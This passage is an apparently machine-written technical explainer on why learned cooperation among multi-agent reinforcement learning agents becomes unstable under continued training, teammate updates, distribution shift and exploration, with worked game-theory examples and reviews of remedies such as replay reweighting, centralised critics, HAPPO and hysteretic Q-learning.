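# Why cooperation between learning agents is unstable over long training and under changed conditions

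## What stable cooperation means when every agent is learning

Multi-agent reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which several programs, called agents, learn by trial and error in a shared environment. Each agent observes its surroundings, chooses actions and receives a number, the reward, that scores the result. It learns by adjusting its behaviour to collect more reward. Applications include traffic control, teams of robots and autonomous vehicles, where one agent's success depends on what the others do.

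Most research in this field studies how agents come to cooperate. But teams that have learned to cooperate often stop as training goes on, or fail when their partners, task or surroundings change. Hao, Yue and colleagues (2026), in *After Cooperation Is Learned*, treat maintaining cooperation under further training as a separate problem from finding it. A poor final result doesn't show whether agents trained from scratch lost cooperation or never learned it.

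### The Markov game

The usual model is the Markov game, also called a stochastic game. *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* (Huh and Mohapatra, 2023) defines it by a set of agents, a set of environment states, a set of actions for each agent, a reward function for each agent, and a transition rule giving the probability that a joint action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$. All the agents act at once at each step. The game is called "Markov" because the rewards and the probability of each next state depend only on the current state and the joint action, not on earlier events.

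A policy is an agent's rule for choosing actions. In the simplest case, it is a table of the probabilities $\pi_i(a_i \mid s)$ that agent $i$ picks action $a_i$ in state $s$. Agents often see only part of the state, and then they do better to base their choices on everything they have observed and done so far. Amato (2026) uses this partially observed case throughout *An Initial Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*.

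What an agent tries to maximise is its expected return, the discounted sum of its rewards:

$$G_i = \sum_{t} \gamma^{t} r_{i,t}$$

The discount factor $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1 and makes later rewards count for less. With $\gamma = 0.8$, a reward ten steps away is worth about a tenth of the same reward now. Agent $i$'s expected return depends on the policies of all the agents, so its best policy generally depends on what the others do. The agents are in a Nash equilibrium when every agent's policy is a best response to the rest, meaning that no agent can increase its expected return by changing its policy alone.

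### Two small games

In a common-interest game, all agents receive the same reward, or at least rank the outcomes in the same order. For example, in the cooking game Overcooked, which many experiments use, the cooks share one score for the soups they deliver. In a mixed-motive game, agents gain from cooperating, but each can also gain by exploiting the others. In CleanUp, a standard example, apples grow only if somebody cleans the river, and an agent can't pick apples while it is cleaning.

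Two games with two players and two actions isolate most of the difficulty.

| | Both cooperate | Only one cooperates | Neither cooperates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stag Hunt | 4 each | cooperator 0, other 3 | 3 each |
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 3 each | cooperator 0, defector 5 | 1 each |

In the Stag Hunt, two hunters can bring down a stag together or each catch a hare alone. Hunting hare yields 3 whatever the partner does, while hunting the stag yields 4 if the partner joins and nothing otherwise. Both hunting the stag is a Nash equilibrium, and so is both hunting hares. The hunters don't rank all four outcomes alike, since if they choose differently, each would rather be the one with the hare. But both prefer the joint stag hunt to any other outcome, and neither gains by deserting a partner who cooperates. The obstacle to cooperation is the risk that the partner won't join the stag hunt, which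 matters a good deal once agents explore at random.

The Prisoner's Dilemma adds a conflict between individual and joint interests. *Equilibrium stability as a driver of cooperation among Q-learners* (Meylahn and Schäfer, 2026) gives the general form as $T > R > P > S$, where $T$ is the temptation payoff for defecting against a cooperator, $R$ the reward for mutual cooperation, $P$ the punishment for mutual defection, and $S$ the sucker's payoff for cooperating against a defector. Here those are 5, 3, 1 and 0. Defecting earns a player 5 instead of 3 against a cooperator and 1 instead of 0 against a defector, so mutual defection is the only Nash equilibrium in a single round, even though both players would be better off cooperating. When the game is repeated, agents that remember the previous round can sustain cooperation in equilibrium for some payoffs and discount factors.

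### How the agents learn

The simplest approach gives each agent an ordinary single-agent algorithm and lets it learn from its own experience. Such an agent, called an independent learner, treats the other agents as part of its environment. Because that environment changes as the other agents learn, the standard convergence guarantees for single-agent learning no longer hold, as Goll, Heitzig and Barfuss (2025) point out in *Deterministic Model of Incremental Multi-Agent Boltzmann Q-Learning*. Independent learning is still common because it is simple, scales to many agents, and often performs about as well as more complex methods.

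At the other extreme, a single controller could learn to choose every agent's actions, but the number of joint actions grows exponentially with the number of agents. Ten agents with five actions each have almost ten million joint actions.

The most common compromise, according to Amato, is centralised training with decentralised execution. During training, the algorithm may use information that no agent will have during execution, such as the full state or the other agents' policies. This information often goes to a critic, a network whose estimates of expected returns are used to improve each policy. During execution, each agent acts only on its own observations. This approach requires a separate training phase, usually in a simulator. Agents that have no such phase and must learn while interacting in the field have to learn on their own.

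### Two meanings of "long horizon"

The phrase "long horizon" can refer to an episode or to training, and the two are easy to confuse.

An episode's horizon is the number of steps until it ends. A long one makes it hard to connect an early action with a late reward. A long training horizon means many policy updates, or many tasks learned one after another, even if each episode is short. Hao and colleagues built CleanUp-lite, a two-agent version of CleanUp with 64-step episodes, and followed its agents through 200 further updates to see whether cooperation lasted.

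Most of the instability comes from long training. Goll and colleagues ran independent learners on the Prisoner's Dilemma with the payoffs above. The game has no lasting state and the agents have no memory of earlier rounds, so the rounds hardly form an episode. With $\gamma = 0.8$, the discount weights add up to $1/(1-\gamma) = 5$, which gives an effective horizon of about five rounds. In one run, what looked like mutual cooperation lasted about two million steps before breaking down.

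Longer sequences of tasks can overturn conclusions in the same way. In *MEAL*, Tomilin, van den Boogaard and colleagues (2025) trained teams of cooks on a series of kitchens. They compared two versions of elastic weight consolidation, a method that penalises changes to parameters that mattered for earlier tasks. The "online" version lets old penalties fade. A score of 1 is the best that one cook could do alone. After 10 kitchens the two versions scored about the same, with averages of 1.60 for the standard version and 1.55 for the online one. After 100 kitchens the standard version averaged 0.23 and the online version 1.45.

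### Drift and shift

Cooperation can break down while the agents are still learning, or after learning has ended. These are different failures and need different remedies.

Drift is a sustained move of the team's behaviour away from cooperation it had already reached. In reinforcement learning, it happens because continued training changes the parameters, and with them the behaviour, even if the task stays the same. A frozen policy, whose parameters no longer change, can't drift in this way, but it can still fail under distribution shift, a difference between the situations met in training and those met later. A new partner or a rearranged kitchen may be enough to make it fail. Hu, Hady and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptability in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, draw a related distinction between how robustly an algorithm trains under varied conditions and how well a finished policy copes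 with new tasks or unfamiliar partners.

Saved copies of the policies help to tell whether further training or a changed environment caused cooperation to fail. If last month's copies still cooperate with one another in the original environment but today's team doesn't, the updates in between caused the failure. If today's team still cooperates well in the original environment and fails only in the new one, the change of environment is the cause.

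Changes in an agent's parameters and changes in its conditions are harder to separate in practice. Tomilin and colleagues also trained one learning cook with eight different frozen partners in turn. Both the cook's parameters and its conditions changed, and both changes contributed when it lost the ability to work with an earlier partner. When all agents learn at once, each agent's update also changes the conditions for the others.

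### Measuring stability

An average payoff can hide whether cooperation lasted. Suppose two teams play the Stag Hunt over 1,000 updates, and each player earns 4 when the team hunts the stag and 3 when it hunts hares. Team A hunts the stag for the first 900 updates and then switches to hares for good. Team B hunts hares for the first 100 and the stag for the remaining 900. Players in both teams average $0.9 \times 4 + 0.1 \times 3 = 3.9$, but only Team B is still cooperating at the end.

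The obvious fix is to plot return over the whole of training for several independent runs. *Provably Convergent Actor-Critic for MARL through Risk-aversion* (2026) plots these curves for a gridworld cooperation game, with ten runs of each training method. Under ordinary training, which maximises expected reward with no penalty for risk, the curves differed from run to run and some may never settle. Averaging the ten runs would have hidden much of this.

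Even a full curve of return can hide a loss of cooperation. In a Prisoner's Dilemma where mutual cooperation earns the pair 6 in total and one player exploiting the other earns them 5, team reward would dip only slightly as cooperation gave way to exploitation. Researchers therefore often measure the behaviour itself.

One such measure is how long cooperation survives. Hao and colleagues start from a policy they have already checked for cooperation, resume training, and stop at regular intervals to test the current policy with learning switched off. They count cooperation as lost at the fifth failed test in a row, because a single failure may be noise or the policy may recover. In one set of 20 runs on CleanUp-lite, 18 failed at least one test, but only 11 failed five in a row. They then average how long cooperation lasted, using the full run length for runs that never lost it.

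Their results from a second game, in which two agents produce and trade goods, show that counting the runs still cooperating at the end of training can miss differences in how long cooperation lasted. They multiplied all rewards by a constant during training, which doesn't change which strategies are worthwhile but does change how the agents learn. In the set-up most prone to collapse, 1 run in 60 was cooperating at the end with rewards doubled, and 3 in 60 with rewards quadrupled. Quadrupling therefore looks slightly better, if anything, at the end of training, but cooperation lasted for an average of 43% of training in those runs, compared with 60% in the doubled ones. These durations depend on how the researcher defines cooperation, which in this game requires a policy to meet five conditions, four of them numerical thresholds.

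Agents that never stop exploring may never lose cooperation for good. Meylahn and Schäfer study pairs that keep moving in and out of cooperation, so they measure the fraction of periods spent in cooperative strategies. This measure needs a very long run. They simulated 200 million periods from ten different starting points and accepted the result for a setting only if the fractions agreed to within 0.05. In some settings they still didn't agree. A shorter run can be more misleading, because some of the Prisoner's Dilemma runs that Goll and colleagues describe would look like steady cooperation to anyone who watched only the first 100,000 steps.

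When tasks come in sequence, stability depends on how much the team retains. The simplest measure, which *The Effectiveness of World Models for Continual Reinforcement Learning* (2022) uses for single agents, is the score on a task just after training on it minus the score on the same task at the end of the whole sequence. A positive value means forgetting. This measure should be reported with the average final score, because forgetting is not the only possible cause of a low average. Tomilin and colleagues attribute the collapse from 1.60 to 0.23 over 100 kitchens to a loss of capacity to learn new kitchens rather than to forgetting. They also warn that the number of soups can stay the same when two cooks swap roles or one does all the work.

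Finally, cooperation may depend on the particular partner. Agents that cooperate in self-play, with partners they trained with, may fail to do so in cross-play, with partners from separate training runs. *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2020) illustrates the difference with a game in which two players win a point if they choose the same one of ten identical levers. Agents that train together soon agree on a lever and score 1, but they score 0 when paired with agents from another run that agreed on a different lever. With choices spread evenly over the levers, the cross-play average is 0.1.

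To measure this, researchers train the same algorithm several times, pair every resulting team with every other, and subtract the average cross-play score from the average self-play score. Wolski, Hoernle and colleagues (2026), in *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?*, read a large gap as a sign that agents rely on arbitrary conventions from training. The gap depends on the task as well as the algorithm. In *OvercookedV2* (2025), agents trained by ordinary self-play did almost as well with strangers as with their own partners in two kitchen layouts, but much worse with strangers in the others. A small gap is also uninformative if the agents play badly, since two teams that never deliver a soup have a gap of zero. Wolski and colleagues therefore excluded half of their 22 implementations for poor self-play before comparing the rest.

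## How teammates' updates change each agent's learning problem

When one agent in a team updates its policy, it changes the problem the others are learning to solve. In Overcooked, if one cook starts fetching onions by a different route, the other cook gets different results from the same actions, even if the kitchen and the recipes stay the same. Researchers call this non-stationarity, or the moving-target problem. The less the agents know about each other's policies, the stronger the effect, according to *A Modular Perspective for Modeling MARL Systems* (2026).

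### The induced decision process

Suppose the other agents keep their current policies for a while. Agent $i$ then faces an ordinary single-agent problem, the induced decision process, whose transitions and rewards are averages over what the others might do:

$$P_i(s' \mid s,a_i)=\sum_{a_{-i}} \pi_{-i}(a_{-i}\mid s)\,P(s'\mid s,a_i,a_{-i})$$

$$R_i(s,a_i)=\sum_{a_{-i}} \pi_{-i}(a_{-i}\mid s)\,r_i(s,a_i,a_{-i})$$

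Here $a_{-i}$ is a joint action of all the agents except $i$, and $\pi_{-i}$ gives its probability under their current policies. When those agents update their policies, $\pi_{-i}$ changes, and $P_i$ and $R_i$ usually change with it, even though the game's rules $P$ and $r_i$ stay fixed.

*Reinforcing the World's Edge* (Malenfant, 2026) proves that this averaging is exact. Whatever policy agent $i$ follows, the induced process and the full game give the same expected return and the same probabilities for what agent $i$ will see and do. The proof assumes that the other agents act on the current state alone and update only between episodes. If they also act on memories of earlier events, the state has to include those memories, which agent $i$ usually can't observe.

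In the Stag Hunt, the induced process is simple. If the partner hunts the stag with probability $p$, hunting the stag yields $4p$ on average and hunting hare yields 3. Agent $i$ should therefore hunt the stag at $p = 0.76$, where it yields 3.04, but hunt hare at $p = 0.74$, where the stag yields 2.96. A change of 0.02 in $p$ reverses the best response. An agent that kept hunting the stag after this change would lower its average payoff by only 0.04 per round, but an agent that keeps learning will learn to stop.

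### How far an update can move a value

The total variation distance between the others' old and new policies is the largest difference in the probability they give to any set of joint actions. In the Stag Hunt example, it is 0.02. Let $d$ be the largest such distance across all states, and let $\Delta$ be the difference between the highest and lowest possible rewards.

Now hold agent $i$'s own policy fixed. The others' update can change its expected reward at one step by at most $d\Delta$. It can also change which state comes next. Two states can differ in value by at most $\Delta/(1-\gamma)$, so this second effect is at most $\gamma d\Delta/(1-\gamma)$. Together they come to $d\Delta/(1-\gamma)$. The same change can recur at every later step, and summing with discounting multiplies it by another $1/(1-\gamma)$:

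$$|V_i^{\text{new}}(s)-V_i^{\text{old}}(s)| \le \frac{d\,\Delta}{(1-\gamma)^2}$$

This is a version of the simulation lemma, a standard result about running one policy in two slightly different environments.

Suppose an agent has four teammates and each moves its policy by 0.001. If they choose their actions independently, their joint policy moves by at most the sum, $d = 0.004$. The agent's values span a range of $\Delta/(1-\gamma)$, and the bound on their change, as a share of that range, is $d/(1-\gamma)$. This is $0.004/0.01$, or 40%, when $\gamma = 0.99$, but 2% when $\gamma = 0.8$.

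The 40% is an upper bound, and the actual change may be far smaller. If the teammates only switch between two equally good routes that never cross agent $i$'s path, agent $i$'s value doesn't change. The bound is also loose. *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma* (Lobel and Parr, 2024) shows that the usual proof can count more than 100% of the probability as misplaced over a long run. The paper's exact worst case for these numbers is about 28.7% of the range.

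A simple game comes very close to that figure. A team earns 1 per step as long as all four teammates hold up a bridge, and nothing from then on once any of them lets go. At first they never let go, but after an update each lets go with probability 0.001 per step. Agent $i$'s value falls by about 29%, because the small chance of permanent failure at each step adds up over many steps.

### Old data and lagging targets

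Q-learning, the most common method for independent learners, estimates the return $Q(s,a)$ from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and acting as well as possible afterwards. After each step it moves the estimate towards a target, the reward plus the discounted value of the best next action:

$$y = r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a')$$

Convergence proofs for single-agent learning need rewards and transitions to stay fixed so that random errors average out. Independent learners lose these guarantees because, when a partner is also learning, each agent averages samples from several different problems. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) points out that an agent's return can change even when its own policy doesn't. The agent can't easily tell whether its own actions or a partner's update caused a drop in reward.

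Learning can still succeed without the proof, because an agent that adapts faster than its partners change can keep up with them. But two agents may also keep adapting to each other endlessly, as in rock-paper-scissors.

In deep Q-learning, teammates' updates can also make an agent's stored experience outdated. The agent stores past transitions in a replay buffer and trains its network on random samples from it, which makes better use of the data and keeps the network from overfitting to recent episodes. But each transition depends on what the teammates were doing at the time, so an agent may keep learning to avoid a doorway long after a teammate has stopped blocking it.

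The targets can also lag. Deep Q-learners usually compute them from a delayed copy of the network, because training is unstable if the targets change sharply at every update. In Yamaguchi's *Emergent Coordination and Phase Structure in Independent Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025), the copy moves 0.1% of the way towards the current network at each update. It therefore lags by about 1,000 updates on average, so its value estimates partly reflect the team's earlier behaviour.

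A recent failure with a different cause suggests that constantly changing even a small part of the reward can be enough to upset training. In *Regime-Conditional Stabilisation of LLM-Augmented Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a language model kept revising an extra reward meant to guide the agents. This reward was only about 5% as large as the main one, so the paper attributes the failure to the constant revision rather than the reward's size. The paper leaves open the theoretical question of how the error in the targets grows as the buffer ages.

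### Reweighting or labelling old experience

The first deep multi-agent systems avoided stale data by disabling replay or keeping only recent transitions, according to *A Review of Cooperative Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019). In *Stabilising Experience Replay for Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2017), Foerster, Nardelli and colleagues tried to keep the old data and correct for its age.

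Their first method gives each stored transition a weight:

$$w = \frac{\pi_{-i}^{\text{now}}(a_{-i}\mid s)}{\pi_{-i}^{\text{then}}(a_{-i}\mid s)}$$

If four teammates are each half as likely to repeat what they did, the transition counts for $0.5^4$, or one sixteenth, as much as it did when new. The second method adds a "fingerprint" to the network's input, made up of the training iteration and the exploration rate when the agent collected the data. The network can then learn that the same situation was worth less early in training, when the teammates were acting almost at random.

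They tested both methods on small battles in the video game StarCraft, where three or five marines, each controlled by its own agent, fought an equal number controlled by the computer. Training lasted 2,500 episodes. Ordinary replay beat no replay in every setting, so using stale data was still better than discarding it. For networks without memory, labels improved performance greatly and weights only slightly. Recurrent networks, which carry information from one step to the next, gained less, and with three marines neither method helped them. These networks could already estimate the stage of training from how random the marines' movements looked.

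Both methods have limits. Weights require a record of the teammates' action probabilities, and they are only approximate when agents see just part of the state. As exploration fell from 100% to 2%, most weights became tiny, so few transitions had much influence. Foerster and colleagues had to restrict the weights to between 0.01 and 2, which reduces noise but introduces bias. Labels avoid this problem, but an iteration number only indirectly indicates what the teammates were doing, and it is meaningless for a partner from another training run. The evidence from StarCraft is nine years old and covers two small battles, though *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still describes labels as a remedy for stale data.

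### Centralised critics

A centralised critic estimates the value of a joint action instead of one agent's action. MADDPG (2017) and COMA (2018) made this approach popular. To work out how much each agent contributed, COMA also compares that agent's action with its alternatives while holding the other agents' actions fixed.

According to Papoudakis, Christianos and colleagues (2019), in *Dealing with Non-Stationarity in Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, an agent trained this way perceives its environment as stationary. The equation for the critic's value shows why that is only partly true:

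$$Q_i^{\pi}(s,a)=r_i(s,a)+\gamma\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\sum_{a'}\pi(a'\mid s')\,Q_i^{\pi}(s',a')$$

When the critic takes the full state and every agent's action as input, the reward and the transition probabilities no longer change as teammates update. But the last sum depends on the team's policies $\pi$, which are still changing. It contains the next step's policies directly and those of all later steps through $Q_i^{\pi}$. In *Influencing Long-Term Behavior in Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, Kim, Riemer and colleagues (2022) likewise object that the method assumes the other agents will keep following their current policies.

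### Smaller steps, taking turns and different speeds

If large policy changes cause instability, making them smaller may help. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a widely used single-agent method, calculates the ratio of the new to the old probability of each action taken. Its objective gains nothing more from pushing this ratio outside the range from $1-\epsilon$ to $1+\epsilon$. MAPPO applies PPO to teams, typically with a centralised critic, and updates all the agents at once.

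PPO's clipping only weakly limits each step. With the common setting $\epsilon = 0.2$, a policy can move by up to 0.1 in total variation even if all its probability ratios stay inside the clipping range. Four teammates could together move by up to 0.4. With $\gamma = 0.99$, the bound derived above would then be 40 times the whole range of values, too large to rule anything out. The ratios can also leave the range, because PPO only removes the incentive to do so.

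Even small steps can conflict. For example, suppose two robots meeting in a two-lane corridor score 1 if they choose different lanes and 0 if they choose the same one. If they choose the right lane with probabilities $p$ and $q$, their expected score is $p(1-q)+q(1-p)$. Both start in the left lane, so each would do better by switching if the other stayed.

If both switch completely, they collide again and score 0. If each moves only to a 0.1 probability of choosing the other action, the score rises to 0.18. But if they keep taking equal small steps, both probabilities reach 0.5, where the score is 0.5 and neither robot can improve it alone. If they take turns instead, the first robot switches, the second sees this and stays, and they score 1.

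HAPPO, or heterogeneous-agent PPO, applies the same idea to larger teams. The agents update one after another, and each takes the earlier updates into account. Yu, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Improving monotonic optimization in heterogeneous multi-agent reinforcement learning*, describe the correction. Before agent $i$ updates, the algorithm multiplies the team's advantage (how much better a joint action is than the team's average in that state) by

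$$F_i=\frac{\bar\pi_{1:i-1}(a_{1:i-1}\mid s)}{\pi_{1:i-1}(a_{1:i-1}\mid s)}$$

where $\bar\pi$ denotes the policies already updated. In theory, the team's expected return then never falls from one round of updates to the next. MAPPO has no such proof, as *Multi-Agent Guided Policy Optimization* (2025) points out.

HAPPO's guarantee has conditions that many teams don't meet. Agents often share one network to save computation. Yu and colleagues show that updating the first agent then also changes agents that haven't had their turn, which makes the later ratios $F_i$ wrong. *Multi-Agent Guided Policy Optimization* proposes a method that allows shared networks and simultaneous updates, and proves that it improves the return when policies are tables. Even if the return never falls, it can stay low. For example, if both hunters are catching hares, neither gains by switching to the stag on its turn.

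Agents can also learn at different speeds, so that a fast learner can settle on a good response to a slow one before the slow one changes much. *Online Change-point Detection for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists learning rules with several timescales among recent proposals for teams without a central controller. However, the team can't improve much faster than its slowest members, and somebody has to decide which agents learn slowly.

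### A map of where coordination fails

Yamaguchi studied when teammates' updates destabilise independent Q-learners. The agents move on a square grid that is 8, 16, 24 or 32 cells wide and try to reach a single goal. An agent loses 0.005 in reward for each step and gains 1 for reaching the goal. The number of agents ranged from about 3% to 50% of the number of cells. The study excluded the most crowded version of the largest grid, leaving 19 conditions, each with 50 random seeds and up to 1,500 training episodes.

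Yamaguchi placed each condition on a "phase map" with two axes. One is the share of test episodes in which every agent reaches the goal with exploration switched off. The other is a stability score, $1 - v/v_{\max}$, where $v$ is the variance of the temporal-difference error during training and $v_{\max}$ is the highest variance in any condition. The temporal-difference error is the gap between the target $y$ and the current estimate $Q(s,a)$.

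Agents scored well on both measures in small, sparsely filled grids. On the 16-cell-wide grid, 16 agents soon learned to arrive close together and kept doing so. On the 24-cell-wide grid, 18 agents repeatedly lost their coordination and recovered it. In crowded grids, success fell close to zero. Yamaguchi attributes the instability between these extremes to drift in each agent's induced transitions, which are the probabilities of moving from one state to another given its teammates' current policies.

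The evidence for that explanation is weak. Yamaguchi did not measure the change in the transitions directly, but used the variance of the temporal-difference error as a proxy. Exploration, chance and a poorly fitted network can also raise that variance. The paper's main text also contradicts its appendix. The main text reports that stability falls as grids become larger or more crowded, but the appendix reports higher variance on the small grids and no consistent effect of crowding.

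The agents aren't fully independent, because they share one network and one buffer of 100,000 transitions. If every agent's step goes into the buffer, it holds about 780 full-length episodes for two agents on the smallest grid, but fewer than four for 144 agents on the 24-cell-wide grid. The conditions would then have differed greatly in how old their training data was, as well as in size and crowding.

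Yamaguchi also removed the labels that let the shared network tell the agents apart. Success then no longer varied with crowding, and the variance stayed low, which Yamaguchi takes as evidence that drift had disappeared. But Yamaguchi defines drift as the difference between one agent's transitions and the team's average. Agents with identical policies don't differ in this way, but their teammates' behavior still changes each time the shared policy is updated. The study gives good evidence that coordination on this task depends on the grid's size and crowding, and that agents can gain and lose it during training, but not that drift is the cause.

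### Partners as a source of continual learning

In continual learning, an agent faces a sequence of changing problems and has to keep adapting. Malenfant argues that learning partners create such a sequence even if the game never changes, and asks how long something the agent has learned will stay useful.

Take a pattern of behaviour such as "find the key, then open the door", and call the share of successful episodes that contain it its coverage. Suppose the coverage starts above some required level by a margin $m$, the agent initially succeeds with probability $p_0$, an episode has at most $H-1$ transitions, and each update moves the partner's policy by at most $\delta$. If the agent's own policy stays fixed, the coverage will remain at or above the required level for at least

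$$\left\lfloor \frac{m\,p_0}{\delta\,(H-1)} \right\rfloor$$

updates. With a margin of 0.1, a success rate of 0.5, ten transitions and $\delta = 0.001$, that is five updates. Halving the partner's step doubles it to ten.

The pattern may last much longer than this guaranteed minimum, and may last forever if the partner stops changing. If the partner keeps moving in a direction that undermines the pattern, the pattern's lifetime is inversely proportional to the partner's learning rate. Malenfant confirmed this relationship almost perfectly in a small two-player corridor game, where the coverage could be calculated exactly.

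Malenfant then ran two registered experiments, fixing the methods and analysis before the final runs. Each had 64 runs and tested whether falling coverage predicts failure. Malenfant measured this with average precision, which is 1 when a warning score ranks every coming failure above every non-failure.

In a control task where a system had to stay within set limits despite disturbances, coverage scored 0.592, against 0.355 for the trend in returns. Intervening when coverage gave a warning raised the reward from 0.4604 to 0.9944, close to the 0.9945 achieved with perfect foresight. In the second experiment, which used handwritten digits with an added visual cue, coverage had only a small advantage, scoring 0.384 against 0.345 for a measure of how strongly the classifier relied on the cue. These results support coverage as a warning signal in changing environments, but as Malenfant describes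 them, neither experiment involved learning partners.

The evidence with learning partners is exploratory. It comes from eight pairings in Level-Based Foraging, a game in which agents collect food together. The warning score that Malenfant had registered in advance reached only 0.526, well below the 0.743 for the trend in returns. Malenfant then switched to the recent fall in coverage over three saved copies of the policy, which scored 0.971 on the same eight pairings. Because Malenfant chose this score after the first one had failed, it needs a test on new pairings.

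### Active Markov games

Kim and colleagues make the partners' learning part of the game, whereas all the remedies so far treat it as a disturbance. Their active Markov game extends an ordinary Markov game with each agent's policy parameters $\theta_j$ and an update rule, which gives the probability of the agent's next parameters from its current ones and its latest experience. The game moves through pairs $(s,\theta)$, where $\theta$ contains the parameters of all the agents. Each agent's induced process keeps changing, but the rules for moving from one pair to the next stay fixed.

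Over time, the process settles into a long-run distribution $\mu$ over these pairs, though it may keep cycling through several policies. An agent in an active Markov game tries to maximise its average reward under that distribution. If there is no cycle, this is

$$\rho_i=\sum_{s,\theta}\mu(s,\theta)\sum_a \pi(a\mid s;\theta)\,r_i(s,a)$$

Agent $i$'s behaviour affects what the other agents experience, which affects what they learn and therefore which policies appear in $\mu$. Choosing a policy partly for this effect is a form of opponent shaping.

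The long-run average matters because influencing a partner can take a long time. Suppose two players must agree on one of two concerts. The first player gets 2 per round from its favourite, 1 from the other, and nothing when they disagree. Its partner is a Q-learner that starts by always choosing the other concert. If the first player discounts future rewards with $\gamma = 0.99$, holding out is worthwhile only if the partner switches within 68 rounds. If it maximises its long-run average reward instead, it will hold out for any finite time.

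Kim and colleagues built a practical method, FURTHER, which infers the partners' policies from their actions and predicts how they will change. They tested it with 20 random seeds per experiment. In a game like the one above, FURTHER consistently led the Q-learner to the better outcome, while a method that also modelled the partner's learning but discounted future rewards often ended in the worse one. Two FURTHER agents with identical rewards consistently reached the better of two equilibria, while pairs trained with the other methods sometimes reached the worse one. In simulated robot sumo wrestling, FURTHER won 60.6% of its matches against the discounting method and 63.9% against one with centralised critics.

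The most relevant of these tests for teams is the two-agent game with identical rewards, which has only two actions. It tests which equilibrium the agents reach, not whether cooperation survives a later change in how the partners learn. FURTHER also relies on assumptions that may fail in larger systems. The partners' update rules must stay the same, and the long-run average is independent of the starting point only if random exploration can reach every policy and then fades away. The average-reward objective gives no weight to how long the team performs badly before it settles, although FURTHER's training does take this period into account.

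## How exploration and noise undo coordination that has been learned

Learning agents can disrupt cooperation even if their preferences never change, because they explore. They sometimes take random actions to find out what those actions yield, which makes them less reliable partners. In some games, a small loss of reliability is enough to give cooperating a lower expected payoff than not cooperating, even for agents whose interests are compatible.

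### A tipping point in the Stag Hunt

In the Stag Hunt described earlier, hunting hare is worth 3 and hunting stag is worth $4p$ on average, where $p$ is the probability that the partner hunts stag. Hunting stag is therefore better only if $p$ is above 0.75.

Suppose each agent picks one of the two actions at random with probability $e$, and otherwise takes the action it prefers. Half of the random picks are the preferred action, so a partner who prefers the stag hunts it with probability $1 - e/2$. Cooperation therefore stops being the better choice once $e$ exceeds 0.5.

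Two hunters can tolerate a lot of exploration, but larger teams can't. If ten hunters must all join in, each of them relies on nine others, and the condition becomes

$$(1-e/2)^9 > 0.75$$

This holds only for $e$ below about 0.063. At $e = 0.1$, each hunter goes after the stag 95% of the time, but the other nine all do so only 63% of the time. Hunting the stag then yields 2.52 on average, less than hunting the hare.

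Cooperation can also fail at exploration rates well below the limit, because agents have to estimate payoffs from a noisy sample. If two hunters have $e = 0.2$, each joins in 90% of the time, so hunting the stag is worth 3.6 on average. Each hunter keeps a running estimate of this value and moves it 10% of the way towards every new reward. Two failed stag hunts in a row lower the estimate from 3.6 to 2.92, and the hunter switches to hares. Its partner now fails nearly every time it hunts the stag, so the partner's estimate soon drops below 3 as well. After that, each hunter finds the other at the stag only one time in ten, and neither has a reason to go back. With a learning rate of 1%, the estimate would fall below 3 only after 19 failures in a row, but the hunters would also learn much more slowly.

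### Relative overgeneralisation

An action that is best with the right partner can look bad when averaged over everything an exploring partner might do. Researchers call this relative overgeneralisation. The usual example is the Climb Game, which Palmer, Savani and Tuyls (2019), in *Negative Update Intervals in Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, use as the basis for their experiments. Both agents receive the same reward:

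| | Agent 2 plays A | Agent 2 plays B | Agent 2 plays C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 plays A | 11 | −30 | 0 |
| Agent 1 plays B | −30 | 7 | 6 |
| Agent 1 plays C | 0 | 0 | 5 |

The best outcome is for both agents to play A. But at the start of training, each agent plays all three actions equally often. Agent 1's average reward is then −6.3 for A, −5.7 for B and 1.7 for C, and C also has the highest average for agent 2. Both agents therefore move to C. Once agent 2 mostly plays C, agent 1 does better with B, which yields 6 instead of 5. Agent 2 then does better with B too, which yields 7 instead of 6. They both stay at B because if either agent tried A alone, the team's reward would be −30.

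A looks best to both agents only if each plays it at least 65% of the time, assuming they split the rest evenly between B and C. A pair that already plays A can therefore keep doing so at exploration rates up to about 52%. The main difficulty in the Climb Game is finding good cooperation, but raising exploration back to 100% later in training would again give C the highest average payoff.

Sheng, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Negotiated Reasoning*, describe two forms of the problem, one in training and one in execution. In training, it occurs when an agent expects its partners to act differently from how they would under the best joint policy. In execution, it occurs when the team would do better if an agent knew the others' actions. For example, two robots may have learned to use different lanes of a corridor, with either arrangement equally likely. If each then picks its lane independently,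 they collide half the time. Sheng and colleagues prove that agents avoid both forms if their expectations match their partners' best policies in training and their partners' actual actions in execution. Their method meets this condition by having agents revise their proposed actions in response to one another's, which requires information that independent learners don't have.

### Optimism about partners

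Independent learners can instead give less weight to bad outcomes, since a partner's exploration may have caused them. Hysteretic Q-learning does this with two learning rates. If $\delta$ is the temporal-difference error, the update is

$$Q \leftarrow \begin{cases} Q+\alpha\delta & \text{if } \delta>0\\ Q+\beta\delta & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

with $\beta$ smaller than $\alpha$. In the Stag Hunt, the average estimate for the stag settles where upward and downward movements balance, at $\alpha p(4-Q)=\beta(1-p)Q$. Writing $\rho$ for the ratio $\beta/\alpha$, this gives

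$$Q=\frac{4p}{p+\rho(1-p)}$$

The estimate exceeds 3 when $p > 3\rho/(1+3\rho)$. With $\rho = 1$, this is the ordinary threshold of 0.75. With $\rho = 0.5$, the threshold falls to 0.6, so the hunters can explore at rates up to 0.8 instead of 0.5.

The extreme case is distributed Q-learning, which never lowers an estimate. According to Amato, it can find the best joint policy if the agents observe the full state, the game itself is deterministic, and each agent also stores its best action so far. But an agent using it would keep hunting the stag even after its partner had left for good.

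Lenient Q-learning starts out optimistic and becomes less so. Each pair of a state and an action has a temperature $T$, which falls as the agent revisits that pair. The agent ignores a negative update with probability

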